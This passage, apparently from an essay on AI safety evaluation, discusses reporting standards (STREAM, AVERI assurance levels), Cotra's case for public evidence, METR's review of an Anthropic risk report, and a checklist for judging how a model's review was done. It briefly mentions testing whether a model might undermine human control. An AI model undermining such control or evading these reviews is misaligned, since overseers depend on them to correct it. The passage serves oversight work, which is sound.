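Researchers have proposed standards that would make these explanations easier to compare. One is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that follows it reports who graded the answers, how well the graders agreed, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders. It also reports how much time staff had to interpret the results, which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

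If Anthropic had applied STREAM's questions to the February survey, the answers would have exposed several of the problems METR found. But STREAM is a reporting standard and sets no minimum for quality. A developer could comply fully even if one person had graded everything in an afternoon, as long as it disclosed this. Readers would at least know how little review there had been.

Other proposals grade how much confidence an audit deserves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, described four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, the evidence should be strong enough to support agreements between governments that suspect each other of cheating. The number of hours spent isn't enough to judge an audit, because an auditor could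 spend 1,000 hours on documents the company selected and still miss whatever it left out.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects that talk of auditing is premature. She points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would therefore rather make the evidence public, so that more people can help work out what good standards would be.

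This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to certifying factual claims, such as how many employees answered a question or whether a test covered the final version of a model. METR already separates the two to some extent. It breaks a risk report into claims and rates each one for the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information, then says whether it agrees. A company could provide adequate facts but fail the review because of its argument, as Anthropic nearly did in METR's updated review of the February report.

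To judge whether the review of a particular model was adequate, a reader would need to know:

- how many transcripts the tests produced, how many people read in full, and how they chose them;
- who the readers were, what they knew about the subject, who employed them and how many hours they spent reading;
- how often the automated graders missed real failures and raised false alarms on this model, and how many human labels those figures rest on;
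- how many planted failures the reviewers caught, and how often they flagged harmless transcripts;
- which version of the model each test covered, and what changed before release;
- what result would have stopped or delayed the release, and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand;
- which warnings staff dismissed, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the final decision;
- what outside reviewers could see and whom they could question, who paid them, and whether the developer could block or redact their findings.

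Most of these are counts, dates and names of roles that a developer should already have. METR thought Anthropic's redactions in 2025 were fair because the details would plausibly have helped competitors. The number of transcripts that people read seems unlikely to help them.
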